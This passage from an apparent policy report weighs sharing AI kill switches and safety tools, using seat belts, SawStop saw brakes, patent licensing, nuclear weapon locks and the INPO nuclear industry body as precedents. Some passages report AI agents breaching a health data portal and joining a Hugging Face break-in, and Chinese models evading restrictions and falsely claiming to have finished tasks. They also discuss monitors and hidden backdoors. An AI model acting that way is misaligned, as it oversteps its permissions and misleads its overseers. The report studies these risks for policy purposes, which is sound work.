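Belt use rose most when states made it compulsory. New York's law, the first in the country, took effect on 1 December 1984, according to Marist Poll. Observers found 16 per cent of people there wearing belts before the law, 57 per cent three months after it took effect and 46 per cent after nine months, according to CDC's *Seat Belt Use*. Deaths among vehicle occupants in New York fell by 17 per cent in the first nine months of enforcement. A 1985 study commissioned by carmakers, which Marist Poll also cites, found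 that 86 per cent of Americans believed belts saved lives but only 41 per cent used them, so ignorance was not the main obstacle.

Nationally, belt use rose from 11 per cent of adults in 1982 to 85 per cent in 2008, according to AP's *CDC* (2011). NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) found that 91.3 per cent of people in front seats wore belts in 2025. The rate was 91.9 per cent in states where police can stop a car for an unfastened belt alone and 88.7 per cent elsewhere, a gap within the survey's margin of error. New York's before-and-after figures are better evidence that laws changed behaviour. Similarly, Germany made belts compulsory in 1976 but did not fine people until August 1984, when use rose from about 60 to over 90 per cent.

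Belts also provide one of the longest-running tests of risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously, which shifted some harm to pedestrians. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in 2003 with data on belt use in every US state. They found no significant evidence that belts led to more careless driving, though belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA assumed. This is mildly reassuring about sharing safety tools, although AI developers, unlike drivers, have rivals to beat.

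A developer that gave away its kill switch would have taken only the step Volvo took around 1963, when it let other carmakers use its seat belt design for free. Even with that design and several laws, American carmakers and drivers took decades to fit belts and wear them.

### How SawStop's brake works

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, devised a brake for it in 1999. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a person who touches the blade absorbs some of it, because the human body conducts electricity. When the electronics detect the drop, they burn through a thin wire that holds back a spring. The spring pushes a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The blade's momentum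 also carries it below the table.

Someone who touches the blade usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. The owner then needs a new brake cartridge and often a new blade. Metal or very wet wood can also trigger the brake, so the saw has a setting that turns off the detection for such jobs.

### The failed licences and the lawsuits

Gass first tried to license the brake to established manufacturers. By his account, he came close to a deal with Ryobi in January 2002. Ryobi would have paid 3 per cent of the wholesale price of each saw with the brake, rising to 8 per cent if most of the industry also licensed it. The two sides then failed for months to resolve an error in the contract's wording, and Gass gave up. SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004.

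SawStop later accused its competitors of agreeing in 2001 that none of them would license its saw brake. According to the complaint, they feared that if one of them sold a safer saw, injured customers would sue the rest for not doing the same. A federal appeals court allowed a claim of collective boycott to proceed in 2015, but in 2018 it upheld a ruling that SawStop had sued too late, so the allegation remains unproven.

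The companies had reason to fear lawsuits, whether or not they acted on that fear together. Carlos Osorio, who injured his hand on a Ryobi saw in 2005, argued that SawStop's brake showed a safer design was possible. Ryobi replied that the brake would have made a cheap, light saw heavier and more expensive. A federal jury in Boston awarded Osorio $1.5 million in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the award the next year. Other juries were less sympathetic, including one in Illinois that found for Ryobi in a similar case brought by Brandon Stollings. An appeals court ordered a new trial in that case in 2013 because Ryobi's lawyers had made improper arguments.

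Such lawsuits can push companies to adopt a shared safety tool, since a developer that rejected a proven kill switch might have to explain that choice to a jury after an accident. They can also discourage a developer from being the first to adopt one, because once the tool is on one of its products, people harmed by its other products can ask why those lacked it.

Bosch, the German engineering company, did build a rival saw, the Reaxx. It also detected skin electrically, but it then fired a small gas cartridge that dropped the blade under the table without damaging it, so a false alarm cost the owner less than on a SawStop. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, an agency that can block imports that infringe American patents. In January 2017 the agency found that the Reaxx infringed two SawStop patents and barred Bosch from importing it. As a result, American buyers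 lost the main alternative to SawStop.

### The proposed rule and the monopoly objection

SawStop's founders asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 2003 to require the technology on table saws. The agency began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in May 2017 and revised the proposal in November 2023. The proposed rule limited the depth of a cut but did not require a particular mechanism (Federal Register, 2025). When a probe standing in for a finger approached the spinning blade at 1 metre per second, the saw was allowed to cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. At that speed, a hand travels 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 thousandths of a second.

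The National Consumers League, a campaign group, estimated that table saws cause 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of more than $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. In 2017, the CPSC estimated that its proposed rule would bring yearly benefits of $970 million to $2.45 billion and cost $168 million to $345 million a year. In 2023, it estimated that the revised proposal would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

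People could still disagree about who would pay. In its 2017 proposal, the agency estimated that the retail price of small, portable saws would rise by $200 to $500. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a government office that speaks for small firms, complained in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the agency still had not properly estimated the effect on those firms. Some hobbyists and small builders might also have kept an old saw instead of buying a more expensive one, so fewer injuries would have been prevented.

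Manufacturers also objected that the rule would give SawStop a monopoly. If every saw needed a brake and SawStop's patents covered every practical brake, SawStop could charge what it liked or refuse to license the patents. In early 2024, some companies told the CPSC that SawStop had already refused to license the technology to them (Stuart, 2024, *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*). According to an official analysis quoted in Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*, prices were likely to rise if many firms left the market because of licensing.

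SawStop responded on 28 February 2024 by offering to give US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day the rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said that opponents of the rule had identified this patent as the main obstacle to safer saws, according to Industry Today's *SawStop To Dedicate Key Patent for Table Saw Safety* (2024). SawStop's earliest patents, from applications filed in 2000 and 2001, had begun to expire, since modern US patents generally last 20 years from filing. Dedicating the most important of the later patents to the public would have made it easier for competitors to design a brake.

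But the offer covered only one of SawStop's more than 100 patents. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, which CPSC staff had identified as a possible competitor and whose saw drops the blade when it senses a hand close by. In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”*, two CPSC commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), took the lawsuit as evidence that SawStop meant to keep control of the market. SawStop was entitled to enforce its patents, but a rival could hardly rely on one free patent to invest in a new saw while SawStop was suing over others.

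The timing was also a problem. The rule would have given manufacturers three years to prepare, according to a press release carried by Publicnow (2024), but the patent would have remained in force during that time. Because a US patent covers making a product as well as selling it, rivals could not safely have stockpiled compliant saws without SawStop's permission before the rule barred them from selling any other kind. An early licence to every patent needed to meet the standard, free or at a price fixed in advance, would have answered the objection much better.

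Cheaper patent licences would not have removed most of the cost either. At the 8 per cent that Gass once proposed, the royalty on a saw that wholesales for $300 would be $24, far below the increase of at least $200 that the CPSC expected. Most of that increase would have paid for parts and redesigning the saws. The patents mattered mainly because they let SawStop refuse to license its technology to competitors.

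The CPSC announced on 20 August 2025 that it was dropping the rule, as Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reported. Feldman, by then its acting chairman, said that the agency would not waste resources on rules that reduced consumer choice or gave foreign competitors an unfair advantage, according to the CPSC. He was speaking of several rules, but the remark about foreign competitors could apply to SawStop, which the German company TTS Tooltechnic Systems has owned since 2017. The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and the agency would have to publish a new proposal to revive the rule. SawStop's offer depended on the rule taking effect, so it has not released the patent.

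Volvo had less to lose than SawStop from sharing its invention. Volvo sold whole cars, and the belt was one selling point among many. SawStop built its business on the brake and would have given up its main advantage. Frontier developers are more like Volvo, because they sell access to models, not kill switches. A company such as MuleSoft, which sells a tool for stopping agents, is closer to SawStop. A law requiring such a tool could provoke the same objection as a law requiring saw brakes, unless it settled the licensing terms first.

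### Compulsory licences

A government can issue a compulsory licence, which lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent if they pay the owner a set amount. The CPSC has no special power to order one, but Congress has written such licences into two other safety laws.

Section 308 of the Clean Air Act dates from 1970, the year after the government settled a case accusing carmakers of delaying anti-smog equipment through an agreement with one another. It covers patents that companies need to meet federal limits on pollution from new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants or motor vehicles. The owner must be using the patent or intend it for public or commercial use, and it must not otherwise be reasonably available. There must also be no other reasonable way to meet the limits, and the lack of a licence must threaten to reduce competition substantially or create a monopoly.

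Under section 308, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency must first apply to the Attorney General, who decides whether the case meets the conditions and may certify it to a federal court. After a hearing, the court may order the owner to license the patent on terms, including the price, that it considers reasonable.

Section 153 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the agency in charge of nuclear power, originally the Atomic Energy Commission, decide whether a patent owner had to license an invention to others. The agency could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" after offering its owner a hearing. The invention had to be of primary importance to producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy, and licensing it had to be of primary importance to the aims of the Act. Anyone doing authorised nuclear work could then apply for a licence. A company that held or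 was seeking certain nuclear permits could also apply without such a declaration, if it could not get reasonable terms from the owner and met similar tests of importance.

The owner received a reasonable royalty under either route. If the parties could not agree on the amount, the agency set it with advice from a Patent Compensation Board. The agency had to consider how useful, new and important the invention was, and whether federal money had helped to develop it. But section 153 applies only to patents applied for before 1 September 1979, so it now has almost no effect.

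No company appears to have obtained a licence under either provision. The threat of a licence may still have encouraged patent owners to settle, but private bargaining leaves little evidence. The conditions in section 308 are also hard to meet. If a similar clause had covered table saws, SawStop could have opposed a licence by pointing to Felder's saw as a reasonable alternative while suing Felder for infringement. A law for AI safety tools would work better if it treated an alternative as available only when the patent owner had agreed not to challenge it.

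The size of the payment would affect future inventions as well as present ones. In the earlier example, a kill switch cost $300 million to develop, and its owner saved $200 million in the first year by using it. Another $100 million in royalties would let the owner break even that year, without counting any benefit from safer rivals. If a court set a much lower royalty, the next inventor might wait for someone else to do the work.

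### What a patent licence leaves out

A patent licence lets someone use an invention but does not oblige the owner to help them. This hardly matters for a seat belt, because an engineer can build one from Bohlin's three-page patent. The patent system depends on such disclosure, and US law requires applicants to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it.

A patent can leave out much of what a manufacturer needs to know to make a product, as Covid-19 vaccines showed. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers how to make the vaccine. The World Health Organization set up a centre in South Africa to spread the technology to poorer countries, but Moderna declined to take part. Scientists at Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, had to work out the process using published information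 and help from other researchers. They made their first laboratory batches in early 2022, which was still a long way from factory production.

Much of an AI developer's safety work is likely to be of this kind. A company can keep the code of a monitoring program as a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. It can do the same with the examples used to train the monitor, the level of suspicion that triggers an alarm and the record of past false alarms. None of this has to appear in a patent, and neither section 308 nor section 153 would require a company to hand it over.

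Staff experience, such as knowing when an alarm like OpenAI's in June 2026 justifies stopping a test, is even harder to transfer. A competitor with the same software would still need its staff to learn which alarms matter, probably with help from engineers who had already run the system. A law could order a developer to disclose code and documents, but making its engineers train a competitor's staff well would be much harder. A contract that pays the inventor for that help, and for updates when the tool fails, would probably achieve more than a free patent.

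## Nuclear weapon locks and the question of helping a rival state

The nearest precedent for giving an AI kill switch to a developer in a rival country is how the United States handled nuclear weapon locks. In the early 1960s, American engineers had a new device that stopped anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons aimed at American cities, and a single unauthorised launch could have killed millions of people. American officials told the Soviets, in general terms, how the lock worked. Decades later, the United States refused to share the technology with China and Pakistan.

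### How the lock works

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded switch in a nuclear weapon's arming system that blocks the arming signal until someone enters the right code. The weapon's crew cannot set it off on their own because the code comes from higher command with the order to use the weapon. The earliest PALs were little more than combination locks. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead, and some weapons also have anti-tamper devices that wreck the warhead without a nuclear explosion if someone tries to bypass the lock.

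The United States developed PALs partly because of how it guarded its nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

Most AI kill switches stop a system that is already running, whereas a locked weapon stays off until someone enters the code. The closest AI equivalent is a proposed chip that stops working when its operating licence expires. A weapon lock also does not restrain a leader who has the code and wants to use the weapon.

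Armed forces can install a lock and then leave it open. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had kept the codes on similar locks for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because commanders worried that the locks would delay a launch. The Air Force denies that it ever used such a code.

### Why help an enemy lock its weapons

The threat of retaliation may deter a government, but not a rogue officer or a thief with a stolen warhead. The country they hit might also strike back before learning that no government had ordered the attack. Each side therefore gains when the other has good locks, even if neither trusts the other's leaders.

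Explaining how a lock works can reveal how the weapon works. An engineer who describes how to stop a thief from bypassing the lock may have to disclose where the arming circuits run and which parts can fail without causing a nuclear explosion.

Good locks can also make an arsenal easier to keep ready, which is a form of risk compensation. A government that trusts its locks can give weapons to more units in the field and keep warheads mounted on missiles. China, for example, long stored most of its warheads away from their missiles, which guarded against unauthorised use. Better locks would have given China one less reason to store them separately.

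The country receiving the lock worries instead that a device that can block a weapon could also block it in wartime, and that the supplier might have left itself a hidden way to do so.

### Four American decisions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined American help with nuclear safety and security in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He compared the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s and Pakistan around the turn of the century. In explaining the different outcomes, Ding puts more weight on the technology than on political factors such as good relations or the apparent likelihood of an accident. People can explain a simple device from a distance, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Engineers on both sides need to know and trust one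 another to pass on that knowledge without also giving away weapon secrets.

The Soviet Union received the least detailed help. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the US Defense Department's top lawyer, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan that Soviet officials could read. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites Ding as saying that early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. The United States kept the detailed engineering to itself. The Soviet Union later installed its own locks, but its leaders already insisted on tight central control of warheads, so they might have done so without American help.

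Russia received much more. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American officials feared that someone might steal or sell a warhead. The United States paid for safer containers, protective blankets and better railway wagons for moving warheads, and for computers to track them. In December 1994 the two governments agreed that their weapons laboratories could exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security. Russia used much of the equipment, and the two countries' scientists worked together for years, though both governments kept their warhead designs secret.

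The United States gave China some help with nuclear security but did not share its weapon locks, known as permissive action links (PALs). Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and security, and was eager to learn. In the mid-1990s American and Chinese laboratories began working together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and they demonstrated some of these in Beijing in 1998. The Clinton administration decided against sharing PALs because it feared revealing too much about American weapons, David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007. The laboratory exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. China publishes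 so little about its warheads that outsiders cannot easily tell what locks it uses.

Pakistan was a partner the United States did not fully trust. Sanger and Broad reported that the Bush administration spent almost $100 million over six years helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. The administration withheld PALs, again partly for fear of giving away American secrets. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret kill switch. Pakistan says it has since developed its own code locks.

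The United States told the Soviet Union about PALs at one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, yet refused to share them with China in a calmer decade, so hostility alone cannot explain the difference. Ding's explanation fits better. By the 1990s the general idea had been public for 30 years, so the only help left to give was the detailed engineering, which was much closer to the secrets of weapon design.

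Even so, four cases cannot show that trust between engineers was the deciding factor. Russia had the closest scientific contacts with the United States, but it also had unusually friendly relations with Washington at the time and the arsenal that worried Americans most. In China's case, fear of spying ended the scientific contacts, so a lack of trust between engineers may have resulted from the political dispute. In Pakistan's case, officials also worried that helping with its warheads would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state.

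### What engineers can share without meeting

McNaughton could explain in a speech that a PAL is a coded switch in a weapon's arming system, with the code kept from the crew. Soviet engineers still had to design the switch, place it where nobody could bypass it, and prove that it would work when a commander gave a genuine order. They did this harder work in the Soviet Union, without revealing Soviet weapon secrets.

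An AI developer could use the same approach. A rival needs no outside help to apply ideas such as running the watchdog on separate hardware or cutting access unless a person renews permission. But connecting a watchdog to thousands of chips so that it stops only the right job requires detailed knowledge of the data centre. An American engineer who helped a Chinese company do this would learn how that company runs its models, and would probably reveal something about how American companies run theirs. The most useful help therefore carries the greatest risk of leaking secrets, and such leaks matter more between rival states than between companies in the same country.

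Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that American scientists had helped France, an ally, with its nuclear weapons programme through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. An AI developer could take a similar middle course by reviewing a rival's plan for a shutdown system and warning it if an agent could disable the system, without describing its own. Each warning would still reveal a little, especially if the rival asked many questions.

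Even this requires people who already talk to one another. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same lesson from PALs, that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Such contact is easy to lose. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries held non-binding talks at the centre in July 2026.

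### Which kinds of AI safety work are least risky to share

Bucknall's co-authors come from universities and research groups in several countries. They looked at four kinds of cooperation on AI safety:

- verification, or ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it
- protocols, or agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents
- infrastructure, such as shared software or computers for safety research
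- evaluations, or methods for testing what a model can do and how safe it is

They then judged how much each kind might advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
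|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank as the safest because they mostly write down what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a dangerous ability has to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon also requires expert knowledge that governments prefer to keep secret. Infrastructure ranks as the riskiest because people can use shared computers and software for many purposes, including building more capable models.

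These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They leave out the benefits of cooperation, so the safest area could be the least useful. For example, a country could sign many protocols and still be unable to stop a misbehaving agent.

The table has no row for kill switches, and the risk would depend on what the developer shared. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms would count as a protocol. A working program for halting agents would be closer to infrastructure, which has a higher risk of backdoors. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an option in between, cooperating on tests of the systems that monitor and control AI models. Two countries could agree on a set of simulated attacks and compare how many their systems caught, without exchanging the systems. The researchers think this would carry less risk than testing each other's models directly, though a score that revealed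 a weak system would still be sensitive.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to share safety tools. Their first formal talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. The two countries did agree in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

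The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). The two governments published slightly different terms, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes side by side. Both governments say the dialogue will cover risks and benefits, and that they will set up a separate channel for incidents. But China calls it an "AI Dialogue" and does not use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

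According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the deal, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Australia had already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce far fewer warnings than Triolo's and would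 probably have excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The White House task force's October order covers part of this in the United States. Even with such reporting, no hotline could have carried a warning about the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI recognised that its own agents had taken part.

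On the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued that Beijing takes AI risk seriously, but that its handling of Covid-19 suggests it would not share what happened after a major security incident. American companies also have reasons to withhold information, since the FTC has used its powers to demand their records. The channel would work better if neither government could use a warning to punish the company that gave it, but the published terms do not promise this.

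By mid-November the channel was still in preparation. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments were establishing it and that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, did not report whether the November meeting had taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, published on 12 November, also described the channel as a proposal. Exchanging testing practices would go further than a hotline, but it falls partly under evaluations, which Bucknall rates as having a higher risk of exposing sensitive information.

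### Should Chinese developers get shutdown tools?

Most of this debate concerns safety cooperation in general, not kill switches. Kyle Chan gives one of the main reasons to help in *China is scared of AI*, an essay for The New York Times. He writes that the models of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are nearly as powerful as those of OpenAI and Anthropic and probably pose many of the same risks. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could reach American computers as easily as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Chan sees room for cooperation because both countries fear cyberattacks and runaway systems, although Chinese officials worry more about political and social harms.

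The RAND analysts accept the comparison with PALs and think the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own sake. Bucknall and colleagues would allow the sharing of a technique that reliably stopped an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided it lowered global risk and revealed nothing sensitive. There is also some reason to expect China to use what it learns. According to Schmidt Sciences, a charity that funds Ding's research, Ding was puzzled to find that China often leads the world on safety measures in civil aviation and nuclear power. However, those industries are much older than AI and have had decades to learn from accidents.

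The main American objection is that the United States could lose its lead by giving such help. President Trump has made clear he does not want to share that lead with China, according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thinks September's limited agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. A good kill switch could help China catch up if it let a cautious company release agents it had been holding back. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on risk management and incident reporting.

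This objection applies more strongly to sharing a finished tool than to sharing an idea. It also applies more strongly to tools that make agents more reliable in everyday work than to a switch that only cuts them off.

Chinese companies might refuse the tools anyway. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Both were talking about limits on AI development, but a kill switch from an American company would raise a more direct fear of hidden backdoors, much like Pakistan's fear about nuclear weapon locks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator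 summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

Software is easier for the recipient to check than a nuclear lock, because the recipient can read the source code, build the program itself and pay outsiders to look for flaws. Bucknall and colleagues suggest this approach for dealing with backdoors in jointly developed verification tools. It works less well for a monitor that is itself an AI model, because nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by reading the model's weights.

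Chinese developers already have some of these safeguards. DeepSeek advises users to restrict what agents may do and to require human approval for significant operations, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, and the Chinese government imposes many rules that American companies follow only voluntarily. Yet in controlled experiments, models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek tried to get around restrictions and falsely claimed to have finished tasks. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern. Chinese companies may therefore have more use for tests of whether their own controls work than for another off switch.

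A kill switch held by the developer would not stop many of the agents that run on Chinese models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish the weights of many of their models, and only the person running a downloaded copy can shut it down. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall argues that the popularity of such models exposes the limits of developer-controlled safeguards. About 70 per cent of adapted models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A published design for a switch would reach people running downloaded copies as well as Moonshot's engineers, who could build their own version without installing American code.

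## Nuclear power operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March. They have shared warnings, methods and inspectors through it ever since. INPO is an example of restricted sharing, because its members keep much of what they share from the public. They mostly share experience rather than devices such as Volvo's seat belt.

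### A warning that never reached the operators

The accident began when the plant lost the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to release the pressure. The valve stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. Steam formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. The operators saw the level in the tank rising and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and the core overheated.

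Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, had faced almost the same problem 18 months earlier. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, who was the shift supervisor, describes how the relief valve stuck open on 24 September 1977 and the operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the operators had been lucky, and that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote 13 months before the accident, and no new instructions followed.

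The Kemeny Commission concluded that the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident if the company had acted on it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the manufacturer had not told its customers. An engineer at another power company raised a similar concern in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on.

Staff at Three Mile Island might not have acted on the warning even if they had received it. Analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and a useful report could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on the subject. The plant's own relief valve had stuck open a year before the accident. Staff then added an indicator light, but it showed only that the control room had sent a signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed.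 A useful system therefore had to make plants act on warnings as well as send them.

### Why the utilities acted together

The accident harmed companies that had done nothing wrong. Within weeks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, got the owners of similar Babcock & Wilcox reactors to shut them down for modifications. It granted no new operating licences for almost a year. Public opposition also grew, and a second accident could have shut down the whole industry.

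The political scientist Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 history of INPO, that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the better utilities saw the unsafe ones as a threat to their own business. In economic terms, this was an externality and something close to a weakest-link problem. Joint inspections gave the better utilities some influence over the weakest plants.

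The utilities planned INPO without federal direction, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). The Kemeny Commission then endorsed the idea and also called for stricter regulation. INPO began work in December 1979.

### How INPO gets its members to improve

INPO's staff read accounts of failures at all the plants and send members a report on those that could happen elsewhere. In June 1989, for example, poor drainage caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. A maintenance crew trying to clear the fault put a cable in the wrong place, which cut power to two pumps, and the operators had to shut down the reactor. By late September, INPO had told other plants about the poor maintenance and training behind the event.

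The best account of INPO's inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site watching staff work and handle simulated emergencies, and took another week or two to review its findings. Inspectors from other utilities could take good ideas home, and INPO posted lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

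INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which means problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. Around 40 per cent of plants had a 1 in 2011, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. The head of a company with a 4 has to explain it to the group right away, and other executives may offer to lend staff. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

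Insurance adds a financial penalty. Utilities insure against damage, clean-up and the cost of lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its policyholders. NEIL charges lower premiums for plants with top grades. It also expects owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, so a utility that left INPO could lose its cover. By 2011, no owner had tried the alternative to membership.

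NEIL's access to the inspections appears to have narrowed. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that NEIL received the full reports. By 2011, according to the oil-spill commission, NEIL could only view the grades at INPO's office. This suggests that an insurer can set prices with much less information than an engineer needs to fix a plant.

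All this cost the members about $99 million in 2010, or slightly under $1 million per reactor. INPO pays salaries that match the industry's, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

### Peach Bottom, a member that resisted

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, ignored INPO's advice for about three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues".

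INPO found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and gave it a grade of 5 after an inspection a year later. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, says that inspection found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", followed up when he found the managers defensive, and met the company's two top executives privately. The regulator, the NRC, also fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for repeated operator errors, and the NRC's chairman later met the chief executive. INPO inspected again in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

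On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses told the company's internal investigators that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep. They also described video games, rubber-band fights and a shift worker asleep on a table under a coat.

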